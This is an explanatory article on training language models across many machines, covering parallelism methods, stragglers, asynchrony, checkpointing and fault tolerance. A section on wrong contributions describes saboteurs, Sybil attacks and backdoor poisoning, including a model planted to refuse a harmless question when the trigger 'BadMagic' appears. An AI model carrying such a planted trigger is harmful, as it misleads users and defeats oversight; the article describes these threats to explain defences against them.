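# Mixed, Unreliable and Malicious Machines in Distributed Model Training

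## How many machines train one model together

Distributed training means training one machine-learning model on many computers at once. Large language models need it because a single processor's memory cannot hold both the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and the working data of training. A single processor would also take far too long to get through the text. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights, on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs). Normally all the processors are of the same type, are in one data centre and belong to one operator. Some research groups and companies also train models on machines in many places that have different owners and are connected only over the internet.

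The usual methods assume that every machine keeps pace, stays until training ends and sends correct numbers. Even machines in a good data centre occasionally break these assumptions, and volunteers' machines do so constantly.

### One training step

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures the model's error on a batch of data. For each batch, a machine computes the gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight increases. The machine then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the basic update rule, which *Pollux* (2020) uses as its running example, the new weights are w(t+1) = w(t) − η·g(t), where g is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the change. Most language models are trained with AdamW, a refinement that uses earlier gradients to rescale the change.

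Data parallelism spreads this step over n machines, or workers. Each worker holds the same weights and draws different data. Worker i computes a gradient g_i on its own batch, the workers average their gradients into g = (g_1 + … + g_n)/n, and every worker applies the same step to its own copy of the weights. Suppose four workers compute gradients of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7 for one weight. The average is 0.4, and with a learning rate of 0.1 all four copies lower that weight by 0.04. If the batches are equal in size, the average is exactly the gradient that one machine would have computed on all n batches combined.

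Workers usually average their gradients with an all-reduce, which combines the numbers from all workers and gives each worker the result. The alternative is a parameter server, a central machine that sends out the weights, collects the gradients and applies the update. The arithmetic is the same, but a parameter server receives each worker's gradient separately and can check it, whereas in a typical all-reduce the workers pass on partial sums, which don't show the individual gradients.

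Either way, the machines must exchange a lot of data. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one all-reduce for a model with billions of weights would take tens of minutes over a home connection, compared with under a second for a complete training step in a data centre.

### Splitting the model, and talking less often

Data parallelism in its simplest form requires every worker to hold the whole model. Pipeline parallelism removes that requirement by giving each worker only some of the layers. The first worker runs a small batch through its layers and sends the intermediate results, or activations, to the next worker. Each worker does the same until the last one computes the loss. Gradients then travel back along the chain, and each worker uses them to update its own layers. Many small batches go through one after another to keep all the workers busy. Large runs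 combine the two methods. Avraham and colleagues split their model, Pluralis-8B, into seven stages and had several workers hold a copy of each, so that averaging takes place only among workers with the same layers.

Another way to reduce communication is to exchange results less often. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), short for Distributed Low-Communication training, brought this to language models by adapting federated learning, a family of techniques for training on data that stays with its owners. In each round, every worker copies the shared weights w, takes H ordinary training steps on its own data without contacting anyone, and ends with different weights w_i. It then sends the difference Δ_i = w − w_i, called the pseudo-gradient. Subtracting in this order makes Δ_i behave like a gradient, since moving against it takes the shared weights towards w_i. The workers average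 these differences, and a second optimiser, with its own learning rate and momentum, applies the average to the shared weights before the next round. With H = 1 and plain gradient steps throughout, the procedure reduces to ordinary data parallelism.

Douillard and colleagues trained a model of 150 million weights on eight workers with H = 500. It reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 15.02, against 15.30 for synchronous data parallelism on the same amount of data, with 500 times less communication. Raising H from 50 to 1,000 made perplexity 2.9% worse. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) also reports that a larger H gives a worse model, because the copies drift further apart before they are averaged, so their average matches less closely the direction that frequent synchronization would have given.

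The method can also fail outright. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, tried it on three workers with different GPUs at two universities. Training diverged quickly under the recommended settings, though this was one small test without retuning. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used a descendant of DiLoCo to train a model of 72 billion weights over the internet, though with only 30 local steps per round.

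### Late, missing and wrong

A problem inside one worker affects the others only through that worker's contribution, which arrives late, never arrives, or is wrong.

In a synchronous step, every worker must wait for the slowest one, the straggler. If seven workers need one second and an eighth needs three, the seven are idle two thirds of the time. Asynchronous training avoids this by letting each worker send its gradient as soon as it is ready, but other updates may have changed the model since the worker read the weights. This is usually measured by staleness, the number of updates made between when a worker reads the weights and when its gradient is applied. For example, a gradient computed from version 100 and applied to version 107 has a staleness of seven.

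One missing contribution can stop the whole training run. Avraham and colleagues describe how standard data-centre software fixes the list of participants at the start. If one vanishes during an all-reduce, the rest hang until a time limit expires, the job aborts, and training restarts from the last saved copy of the weights. The Llama 3 405B run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, even in a well-kept cluster. On the open internet there is also churn, with workers joining and leaving during training. While the other machines wait, they can't tell a missing contribution from a late one, so every system needs a deadline. A tight deadline throws away the work of slow but honest machines.

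A wrong contribution arrives on time and in the right format, but it contains billions of numbers, so no person can judge it by eye. It can have any of four origins, which differ in the sender's intent, if there is any.

Hardware error is the most innocent source of wrong results. In silent data corruption, a processor returns a wrong result without any error signal. Meta attributed six interruptions of the Llama 3 run to it, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained fifteen machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and trained identical models on each of them and on a healthy machine. In any single step, the error in the gradient was at most about 5% of the gradient's size. Over many steps, the weights drifted to different values, though the loss remained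 similar. During fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a narrower task, some of the faulty machines produced sudden jumps in loss that in some cases ruined the weights. *TrainSDC* (2026) found that some faults faded while others left lasting damage, and that dense faults made unprotected training diverge.

Free riding means trying to get credit without doing the computation, for instance by copying another worker's submission. It becomes tempting when a run pays its contributors. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a paid run with a mechanism to ensure that participants perform unique computations. A copied gradient can be correct, but the run then counts and pays for the same data twice, and the model learns from less data than it appears to.

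A saboteur, by contrast, wants the run to fail. One saboteur is enough if the system takes a plain average of the workers' updates, because a single worker can move that average to any value.

An attacker who plants a hidden behaviour needs the training run to succeed. *FedGraph* (2026) defines a backdoored model as one that behaves normally on clean inputs and produces the attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a harmless question about technology in classrooms when the question contains the word "BadMagic". Because such a model still works on ordinary text, its average loss is of little use for detecting the backdoor. The same paper measured how a backdoor spreads among 16 machines that pass updates to their neighbours, and found that honest machines absorbed part of a single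 attacker's backdoor and relayed it in the next round.

### Byzantine workers and Sybil attacks

Theorists cover all these cases with the term "Byzantine worker", which means a worker that may send anything, through error or malice; f is the number of Byzantine workers among n workers. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) asked how loyal generals can agree on a plan when some of the generals are traitors. They proved that with unsigned messages, agreement is possible only if more than two thirds of the generals are loyal.

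That threshold does not carry over directly to training. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes a reliable parameter server, so the workers do not need to agree on anything among themselves. The difficulty is choosing a good update from n vectors when f of them are arbitrary, which generally requires that fewer than half be bad.

Blanchard and colleagues also assume that the Byzantine workers know everything, including the server's rule and the honest workers' vectors, and can act together. A guarantee against such an opponent holds against every weaker one, so nobody has to predict which faults or attacks will occur. The threat model has to include collusion because a rule that stops any single attacker may fail against two who divide the work.

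Defending against all-knowing Byzantine workers raises the final error by at most a constant factor over what a much weaker threat, data poisoning, already forces. This matters because a real worker sees only its own part of the system, so the stronger defense may be unnecessary. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) compares the two threats mathematically. In data poisoning, a bad worker follows the algorithm faithfully but on corrupted data. When f of n workers are bad, poisoning alone forces a final error of order (f/n)·(ζ²/μ), where ζ² measures how much the honest workers' gradients differ because of their different data, and μ measures how steep the loss remains away from its minimum. A robust method achieves an error of the same order against fully Byzantine workers.

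The proof requires a smooth loss whose gradient stays large wherever the loss is far above its minimum, and nobody has shown that language models satisfy this. Luo and colleagues still list as an open question whether robust rules keep their guarantees at the scale of large language models. The theorists' assumption of an all-knowing attacker is partly realistic, though. In the Covenant-72B run, participants uploaded their pseudo-gradients to storage that every other participant could find, so an attacker who read those files before sending its own would have much of the assumed knowledge.

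All these guarantees depend on the number of workers, so they assume that each worker is a separate party. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many participants. A run with 20 honest workers and a rule that tolerates any minority can withstand five attackers, but not one attacker who registers 25 times and so holds a majority. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible, except under conditions that no large system can meet. A run can require participants to prove their resources before joining, but a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest admissible participant can still present ρ identities. If the tests are not simultaneous, the number has no limit, because the attacker can reuse the same machines for each test. A training run that requires fresh work from every participant in every round comes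 closer to a simultaneous test, provided that it can tell fresh work from copies.

### Who is allowed to take part

How many of these dangers a run must prepare for depends mostly on who controls the machines.

| | One owner | Vetted partners | Permissionless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | The operator's own machines | Parties on an approved list | Anyone who meets the technical conditions |
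| Hardware | Mostly uniform | Mixed, but known | Mixed, often unknown in advance |
| Departures | Failures, with spares at hand | Failures and competing local needs | At any moment, without notice |
| Wrong contributions to plan for | Hardware and software errors | The same, plus a careless or compromised partner | All four kinds, plus Sybil attacks |
| Examples | Llama 3 405B | INTELLECT-1, Psyche Consilience | Covenant-72B, Pluralis-8B |

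*Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the field differently, into organisations that link their own data centres and communities that pool scattered machines. This division is useful for questions of bandwidth, but less so for questions of trust, because it groups communities that admit only people they know with those that admit anyone. INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion weights, had at most 14 participating nodes, all approved beforehand. With so few participants, the organisers can find out who sent a bad update, and one institution cannot easily pose as several.

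A "permissionless" training run can still set conditions for joining. Lidin and colleagues expected each Covenant-72B participant to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre GPUs, and Pluralis-8B admitted machines through a central service that verified their software package and assigned them to a stage. Such conditions restrict which machines can join but are little guide to their owners' intentions.

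### Two kinds of overhead

Slow, absent and dishonest machines all make training less efficient, and so do the defences against them. Efficiency is lost in two ways that are easy to confuse.

Lost machine time is time that processors spend waiting, communicating, restarting or repeating work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 21.9 days of training in which only 77.0% of the elapsed time went into steps that remained in the final run, a loss of about five days. The job recovered from interruptions 103 times, with a median of 9.7 minutes until the first new step. At that rate, the restarts took roughly 17 hours in total, so most of the loss had other causes. The lost time also includes any steps that restarts discarded.

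Extra training is the additional data or steps needed to reach the same loss because updates were stale, noisy, partly missing or corrupted. A run can be inefficient in this way even when every processor is fully busy. *COPUS* (Sakip, Fuadi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the start of training, when a model learns more per example from small batches. With a large fixed batch, a model with 3 billion weights took 47 minutes to reach a loss that the paper's adaptive system reached in under two minutes. The paper measures progress as goodput, which is throughput (examples per second) multiplied by statistical efficiency (progress per example). The Beam report uses the same word to mean only the share of time that is useful.

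The two overheads multiply. If machines do useful work 80% of the time and the run needs 10% more training to reach its target, it takes 1.10/0.80, or 1.375, times the machine time of a run with neither problem. Reducing one overhead can increase the other. DiLoCo cuts communication time but may need more training, while recomputing a suspect gradient leaves the update intact but occupies a machine that could have been computing a new gradient.

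## Mixed hardware and the cost of waiting for slow machines

If worker i receives b_i examples and processes v_i examples per second, it needs b_i/v_i seconds. A synchronous step takes the largest of these times plus the time to exchange gradients.

Suppose eight GPUs each process one example per second and eight slower ones each process half an example per second. Together they can process 8 × 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 12 examples per second. If they split a batch of 240 examples equally, each GPU gets 15. The fast GPUs finish after 15 seconds and the slow ones after 30, so the throughput is 240/30 = 8 examples per second, a third below capacity. The eight fast GPUs could process 8 per second on their own, so adding the slow ones doesn't increase throughput. If each fast GPU gets 20 examples and each slow one gets 10, they all finish after 20 seconds and the throughput is 12 examples per second.

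### Stragglers in uniform clusters

Training jobs lose time to stragglers even when all their GPUs are the same type. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined 3,079 language-model training jobs at ByteDance, each on at least 128 GPUs of a single type. They simulated how long each job would have taken if comparable operations had all run equally fast. Of the actual jobs, 42.5% took at least 10% longer than in the simulation, and stragglers wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours.

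Faulty machines accounted for most of the delay in only 1.7% of the slowed jobs, though those jobs took about three times as long as they should have. Uneven work was a more common cause. The last stage of a pipeline also has to compute the loss, and this stage accounted for most of the slowdown in 39.3% of jobs. In other jobs, some workers received longer texts. The computation for attention, the operation that relates the words of a text to each other, grows with the square of the text's length, so one text of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) takes 32 times as much as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens.

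ByteDance had a generous network and regular health checks, and other operators fare worse. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a production study in which slow components affected 59% of jobs with 512 to 1,024 GPUs and delayed them by 34.59% on average. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a job on about 4,000 GPUs whose step time rose from about 4 seconds to more than 200 because GPUs on a few nodes had slowed down. Removing those nodes restored the normal speed. Such faults can be hard to detect. *Guard* (2026) reports that one CPU setting changed training speed by up to 15% without changing the GPUs' measured utilisation.

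### Random delays

Even when workers are equally fast on average, their computing times vary from step to step. *Slow and Stale Gradients Can Win the Race* (Dutta, Joshi and colleagues, 2018) calculates the expected wait for all n workers to finish when these times are independent and exponentially distributed. If the mean time is one second, the first worker finishes after 1/n seconds on average. The exponential distribution is memoryless, meaning that the time a worker has already spent doesn't affect how much longer it will take, so the next one finishes after a further 1/(n − 1) seconds on average. Adding up the intervals gives the harmonic number H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which grows roughly like the logarithm of n. The expected wait is 3.38 seconds for 16 workers and 5.19 seconds for 100.

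This model overestimates the wait for GPUs, because most of a step takes a nearly fixed time. If each worker needs one second plus an exponential delay with a mean of 0.1 seconds, a step takes an average of 1.52 seconds with 100 workers and 1.1 seconds with one. Real delays also include rare extremes. *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2017) timed 100 GPUs training an image classifier. The 98th gradient arrived within two seconds in 80% of steps, but the 100th in only 30%, and the longest wait was 310 seconds.

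Exchanging results less often, as DiLoCo does, helps against random delays. Over 100 local steps, the total time grows a hundredfold but its random spread grows only tenfold, so workers of equal speed finish closer together relative to the total time. This doesn't help with a GPU that always runs at half speed, because it still takes twice as long to finish the 100 steps.

### Sharing the work by speed

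The direct remedy for permanent differences in speed is to give each worker a share of the batch in proportion to its speed. Worker i gets b_i = B·v_i/(v_1 + … + v_n) examples, where v_i is its speed and B is the size of the whole batch. The average then has to weight each worker's gradient by its number of examples, because otherwise an example on a slow GPU with a batch of 10 would count twice as much as one on a fast GPU with a batch of 20. The weighted update is the same as with equal shares, so the method needs no extra training.

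Proportional sharing needs an up-to-date estimate of each machine's speed, which changes when a GPU overheats or a link becomes congested. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for reinforcement learning over ordinary networks that updates a running average of each worker's throughput after every batch. Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. The system divides the generation of those answers among the workers, while a central trainer computes the gradients. In a test with four A100 GPUs and four slower L40s, switching from equal to proportional shares raised throughput from 10,415 to 14,108 tokens per second on one set of mathematics problems (35.5%) and from 10,755 to 13,590 on another (26.4%). If only generation speed affected throughput, these gains would mean that an L40 ran at roughly 60% of an A100's speed. The pool was only mildly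 mixed, and the test didn't cover the exchange of gradients.

Dutta and colleagues also analysed a variant that needs no speed estimates. Every worker computes one small batch after another from the same weights until the server has K batches, so fast workers automatically do more. The server then cancels the unfinished batches, which wastes the work already done on them. With 16 workers and exponentially distributed computing times, collecting 16 batches takes one mean computing time on average, instead of 3.38 when each worker must finish one batch.

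A pipeline assigns each worker a whole number of layers, so the work can only be balanced coarsely. Lin and colleagues adjusted the layers by hand in a four-stage job and gained 9.9%, but the last stage's forward pass still took 1.55 times as long as the others'.

### Leaving out the last few workers

Chen and colleagues proposed backup workers. Each step starts N + b workers, and the server updates the weights as soon as any N gradients have arrived, discarding the b late ones. No gradient is stale, but each update uses fewer examples than the machines could have supplied, so training can take more steps. Doubling N from 50 to 100 cut the number of steps to convergence from 137,500 to 76,200. Chen and colleagues combined such counts with the measured waiting times and estimated that 100 machines would finish soonest with N = 96 and b = 4. Under the exponential model, the expected wait for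 the first 96 of 100 workers is H_100 − H_4, or 3.10 seconds, compared with 5.19 seconds for all 100.

Backup workers help little when some machines are always slower. In the 16-GPU example, the server would have to drop all eight slow GPUs at every step, which brings the throughput back to 8. *Gradient Coding* (Tandon, Lei and colleagues, 2016) also points out that if the workers hold different data, the model might never learn from the data on the slow machines.

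Lin and colleagues add that backup workers suit jobs that synchronise rarely but would cost too much in language-model training. When the model is spread over many GPUs, each spare worker requires another whole group of GPUs. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a compromise in which the run closes a round once, say, 90% of the model copies have sent their updates, and adds the late updates to the next round. This avoids wasting the late updates, but they are one round stale when applied.

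### Computing the same gradient more than once

Gradient coding recovers the exact full gradient even if some workers never answer. Tandon and colleagues illustrate it with three workers and three portions of data, whose gradients are g_1, g_2 and g_3. Each worker processes two portions and sends a single vector:

- Worker 1 sends ½g_1 + g_2.
- Worker 2 sends g_2 − g_3.
- Worker 3 sends ½g_1 + g_3.

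Any two of these vectors are enough to recover the sum g_1 + g_2 + g_3. It equals twice the first minus the second, the first plus the third, and the second plus twice the third. The scheme therefore doesn't require predicting which worker will be late.

Tolerating any s stragglers requires at least s + 1 workers to hold each portion, because otherwise all the holders of some portion could be late at once. Tandon and colleagues proved this bound and constructed codes that need only s + 1 copies. Each worker then does s + 1 times as much work. Tolerating one straggler therefore doubles everyone's work, which saves time only if the straggler takes more than twice as long as the rest. In the 16-GPU example, tolerating all eight slow GPUs requires nine copies. The fast GPUs would need nine units of time to produce a gradient that the uncoded method computes in two, including the wait for the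 slow GPUs.

*Stochastic Gradient Coding for Straggler Mitigation in Distributed Learning* (2019) notes another weakness: an exact code for s stragglers fails when there are s + 1. *Heterogeneity-aware Gradient Coding for Straggler Tolerance* (2019) adapts the codes to workers of unequal speed, but any code that tolerates s stragglers still needs the extra copies. Dutta and colleagues argue that if the data are well shuffled, ignoring late gradients works as well as coding for the same effective batch size and takes less computation. Coding is more useful when each worker holds data that the others lack, which is unusual in language-model pretraining.

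### Updating without waiting

In asynchronous training, no machine waits for the others, so the 16 GPUs reach their full throughput of 12. Dutta and colleagues found that with P workers and exponentially distributed delays, asynchronous updates come about P·log P times as often as synchronous ones. Each update uses one batch instead of P, so the number of examples processed per second rises only by a factor of about log P. The smaller batches also make each update noisier, so at the same learning rate the error falls quickly at first but levels off at a higher value than in synchronous training.

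Asynchrony also makes gradients stale, and mixed hardware makes some staler than others. In the example, the other 15 GPUs deliver 11 updates while a fast GPU computes one gradient, and 23 while a slow GPU does. Staleness can also differ between layers within a single gradient. In a run with 40 workers, Chen and colleagues measured a mean staleness of 14.5 updates for the top layer of an 18-layer network and 39.0 for the bottom layer, because a worker reads the bottom layer's weights first and finishes its gradient last.

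A model with a single weight w shows why staleness can make training diverge. Suppose the loss is ½aw², whose gradient is aw, and every gradient is τ updates old. With learning rate η, the update rule is w(t+1) = w(t) − ηa·w(t−τ). If the gradients are fresh, w settles at the minimum when ηa is below 2. This limit falls to 1 when τ is 1 and to about 0.21 when τ is 7. For long delays it is close to π/(2τ), so doubling the delay halves the largest safe learning rate. Above the limit, w has often crossed the minimum by the time a gradient arrives, and the late correction pushes it further away.

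General convergence proofs contain a similar condition. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) summarises them as showing that asynchronous training converges if the step size shrinks as the maximum delay grows. Under that rule, one very slow machine holds back all the others by lowering the learning rate. Dutta and colleagues proposed shrinking the step separately for each gradient, according to how far the weights have moved since the worker read them. In their test with 40 workers on an image task, this kept training stable where a fixed learning rate did not.

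Staleness reduces accuracy as well as stability. Chen and colleagues simulated it on a small digit-recognition network, whose error rose from 0.36% to 0.47% at an average staleness of 20 updates and to 0.79% at 50. More recently, Ruan and colleagues trained a language model of 4 billion weights by reinforcement learning and varied how many versions old the weights that generated the answers could be. With a limit of one version, the model scored 72.8% on a competition-mathematics test that allowed 16 attempts per problem, compared with 67.4% at a limit of two and 63.0% at four.

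Delays also arise between the stages of an asynchronous pipeline. *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation* (2026) found that these delays do more harm as the number of stages grows. It attributes part of the harm to Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives. Adam rescales the update to each weight separately, which works poorly with late gradients when the loss is steepest in directions that combine many weights. In experiments with up to 3 billion weights, rotating the coordinates to line up with those directions let training reach the same loss in up to 81.6% fewer steps. The comparison is with ordinary asynchronous pipelines, so it doesn't show that the method beats synchronous training. *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier for Large-Scale Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel* (2026) argues that a delay of one step need not be a barrier, but found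 that simple fixes, such as training synchronously at the beginning or the end, were insufficient.

Luo and colleagues describe a compromise called bounded staleness, in which workers run freely until the fastest is a set number of steps ahead of the slowest and has to wait. This absorbs temporary delays, but if the machines are permanently unequal, it only postpones the wait. Suppose the limit is 10 steps and one GPU completes 1 step per second while another completes 0.5. The faster GPU reaches the limit after 20 seconds, and from then on both move at the slower pace. Stale gradients also cause difficulty in runs that guard against sabotage, since a defence can misclassify them as an attack.

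### Fixed time windows and Decoupled DiLoCo

When workers train locally between exchanges, a run can set the length of each round in seconds instead of steps. In a 100-second round, a GPU that takes one step per second completes 100 steps and a GPU half as fast completes 50. No worker waits for another, but the faster worker has usually moved further from the shared weights, so its data have more influence on a plain average. Luo and colleagues point to FedNova, a federated learning method that corrects for unequal amounts of local work. The correction matters most when the workers hold different kinds of data.

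*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, eliminates the common round. Several groups of processors, called learners, each train their own copy of the model. The team divided the weights into 24 fragments, and at every step a central program, the syncer, collects one fragment from the learners, merges their versions and sends the result back. The learners keep training in the meantime, and the result may arrive two steps later.

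The syncer can start merging once K learners have reported. If there is time to spare before the result is due, it waits a little longer, which the team calls a grace window, so that more learners can take part. It weights each learner by the number of tokens the learner has processed since its last update, multiplied by its tokens per step. With equal batch sizes, a learner that has processed twice as many tokens counts twice as much.

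The team tested this by training a model with 2 billion weights on 26 billion tokens, using eight learners, four on each of two generations of Google's TPU processors. The slowest learners were 18% behind the fastest, and the team added another 10% of artificial variation in speed.

| Rule for merging | Useful machine time | Average text score | Average image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
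| Merge after one, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Merge after one, with grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, the syncer usually merged only one learner at a time, and the model became much worse although no processor was ever idle. Adding a short wait restored the quality and still left no processor idle. However, the differences in speed were modest and each learner was a well-connected group of identical chips, so the result gives little evidence about a home GPU that runs at a tenth of the speed of its peers. The design also limits the effect of breakdowns. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, training with eight learners spent 88% of the time on useful work, against 58% for data-parallel training that shrinks and regrows around failures.

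### Memory, links and number formats

All these remedies depend on every worker being able to do the same job at its own pace, but often a worker lacks the memory. In plain data parallelism, a GPU must hold the whole model however small its batch is. At 32-bit precision, a weight, its gradient and the two running averages that AdamW keeps together take 16 bytes. A consumer card with 24 GB therefore holds at most 1.5 billion weights, with no room left for working data. Fully sharded data parallelism reduces the memory each GPU needs by dividing these numbers among the GPUs, but Luo and colleagues note that it doesn't readily support shards of different sizes. With equal shards, the smallest card limits how much the larger ones can store.

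A GPU's speed also depends on the operation it is running. *Rethinking Dynamic Networks and Heterogeneous Computing with Automatic Parallelization* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual estimate of throughput on an operation as the smaller of the GPU's peak arithmetic rate and the rate at which its memory can supply the data. The speed ratio between two GPUs can therefore vary from one operation to another. Throughput also levels off only above a certain load, so a very small share of the work can leave a GPU underused. Wu and colleagues search for a division of the work that takes account of each device's memory and links, but they have tested their method only in simulation.

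A slow link can make a fast GPU a straggler, and giving it a smaller batch doesn't shorten the transfer, because a gradient is the same size however many examples went into it. Ruan and colleagues calculate that sending 16 GB of weights takes 1.3 seconds at 100 gigabits per second and 128 seconds at 1 gigabit per second. A step of reinforcement learning changes only about 1% of the stored weights, so AuroraRL sends just the changes, which come to 202 MB for a model with 8 billion weights. A step of pretraining changes a much larger share of the weights.

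GPU generations also differ in the number formats they support. Newer cards support BF16, a 16-bit format with a range of up to about 3 × 10³⁸. Some older ones offer only FP16, which has finer precision but stops at 65,504 and rounds very small gradients to zero. To prevent that rounding, FP16 training usually multiplies the loss by a large factor and divides the gradients by it afterwards. If one worker skipped the division, its gradient would dominate the average. Luo and colleagues warn that combining gradients in different formats can cause silent errors, which can make training diverge. Converting all gradients to 32 bits before averaging removes the mismatch in range, but small rounding differences remain and make it harder to check one machine's work on another.

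Machines that are too small to hold a whole model can still help train it if each holds a part. Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*, combined full copies of a model, as a data centre would host them, with copies split as a pipeline across four weaker participants. All copies take 50 local steps and then exchange only the largest 0.78% of the entries in their pseudo-gradients, carrying the rest over to later rounds. Participants in a pipeline also compress the activations they send each other by projecting them onto fewer dimensions, which cuts this traffic by 87.5%.

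With eight copies of a model of 512 million weights, the loss was 2.73 without activation compression, 2.84 when all copies used it and 2.82 when half did. The advantage of mixing grew with stronger compression. At 99.9% compression, the loss was 3.07 when all copies compressed and 3.00 when half did. Obeidi and colleagues explain that compression adds a systematic error to the updates, which the uncompressed copies dilute in the average. Training the half-compressed version on 20% more data lowered its loss to 2.75. When the copies used AdamW and synchronised after every step, mixing gave a slightly higher loss than compressing in all copies, 2.83 against 2.81.

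At 1 billion weights, compressing all copies raised the loss by 5.9%, from 2.747 to 2.910. The increase was 3.8% for the smaller model, but the settings differed somewhat, so it is unclear how the increase changes with model size. The speed figures come from a simulation in which processors training a model of 70 billion weights were busy more than 97% of the time over links of 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second. In the training experiments every copy took the same number of steps, so they tested the limits of memory and bandwidth but not the wait for slow machines. Each comparison also had the same number of copies on both sides, so it is unclear whether adding four compressed copies to four full ones makes the full ones learn faster.

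## Machines that fail, leave and join during training

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in Meta's 16,384-GPU training run for Llama 3 405B. They came 3.1 hours apart on average, or one per roughly 50,000 GPU-hours, and about 78% had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. Operators planned another 47 for maintenance or configuration changes. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on effective training.

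If machines fail independently, doubling their number halves the time between failures. At Llama 3's rate, a job on 1,024 GPUs would run for about two days before it failed. Actual rates vary widely. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours for jobs of that size. *SIGMA* (2025) reports a median as low as 2.67 hours for a job on about 1,440 chips of a newly introduced type. That is a failure rate per chip about 13 times Llama 3's.

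### How often to save

A training run regularly saves a checkpoint so that it can resume after a failure. The checkpoint holds the weights, the optimiser's running averages and the position in the training data. Saving more frequently takes more time but leaves less work to repeat after a failure.

Suppose each save stalls training for s minutes, saves are T minutes apart and failures are M minutes apart on average. Saving then takes a fraction s/T of the time. On average, a failure comes halfway between two saves and destroys T/2 minutes of work, so failures waste a fraction T/(2M) of the time. The sum of the two fractions is smallest when they are equal, at T = √(2sM), where the total fraction of time lost is √(2s/M).

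For Llama 3, M is 186 minutes. If a save stalls training for one minute, the best interval is about 19 minutes and the run loses about 10% of its time. If a save takes five seconds, the best interval is under six minutes and the loss falls to 3%. A ten-minute restart after every failure would take another 5% of the run's time.

ByteDance's system ByteRobust reduces both kinds of lost time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how it copies the training state into ordinary memory while the GPUs keep computing, and sends a backup to another machine whenever the network is idle. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, each save stalled training for 13 seconds with a standard method and 0.02 seconds with ByteRobust. ByteRobust can therefore save after every step with less than 0.9% overhead.

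Finding the faulty machine can take longer than loading the checkpoint. When a job hangs, it writes nothing to its logs until a time limit of 30 or 60 minutes expires. ByteRobust identified 5,948 hangs and slowdowns in three months, in addition to 38,236 failures with a clear error message. When a job hangs, it compares what every process is executing, treats the majority as healthy and looks for a group, such as one pipeline, that contains all the outliers. It then removes the whole group without first finding the exact cause, so it may discard eight machines because one or two are faulty. The backups survive because they are stored outside the group.

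Spare machines with the software already loaded replace those that fail. Wan and colleagues keep enough spares to cover 99% of the simultaneous failures they expect, which means four for a job on 1,024 machines. With these measures, a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time training.

### Why restarting everyone stops working

A full restart is practical only if it is short compared with the time between failures. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, put the time between failures at 18 minutes for a Meta cluster of that size. A restart took up to 10 minutes, leaving as little as 8 minutes in 18, or 44%, for training. Restarts also take longer as a cluster grows. Opening the network connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

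The 44% depends heavily on the failure rate. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, the same rate would interrupt a 100,000-GPU job about every 50 minutes. If the job fully restarted each time, it would spend 80% of its time training.

The problem is much worse with volunteers' machines. Suppose 100 volunteers each stay for ten hours on average and leave independently. Someone then leaves every six minutes on average. If a restart takes ten minutes, the chance that nobody leaves during it is e^(−10/6), or 19%, so about four out of five restarts fail before the first training step, and the failure rate rises with more volunteers.

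### Continuing without the absent worker

In data parallelism, the remaining workers can leave a missing worker out of the average, as backup-worker schemes do with late workers. If the data are well shuffled, this only makes the update noisier.

Salpekar and colleagues apply this to groups of machines. They divide 98,000 GPUs into 12 replicas, each of which holds a full copy of the model on 8,192 GPUs. When a GPU fails, only its replica goes offline. If the failure happens during an all-reduce, some GPUs may already have the combined gradient while others don't. The GPUs in each replica therefore check that they have all received it before any of them changes its weights. If one hasn't, the replica discards its gradients and repeats the step.

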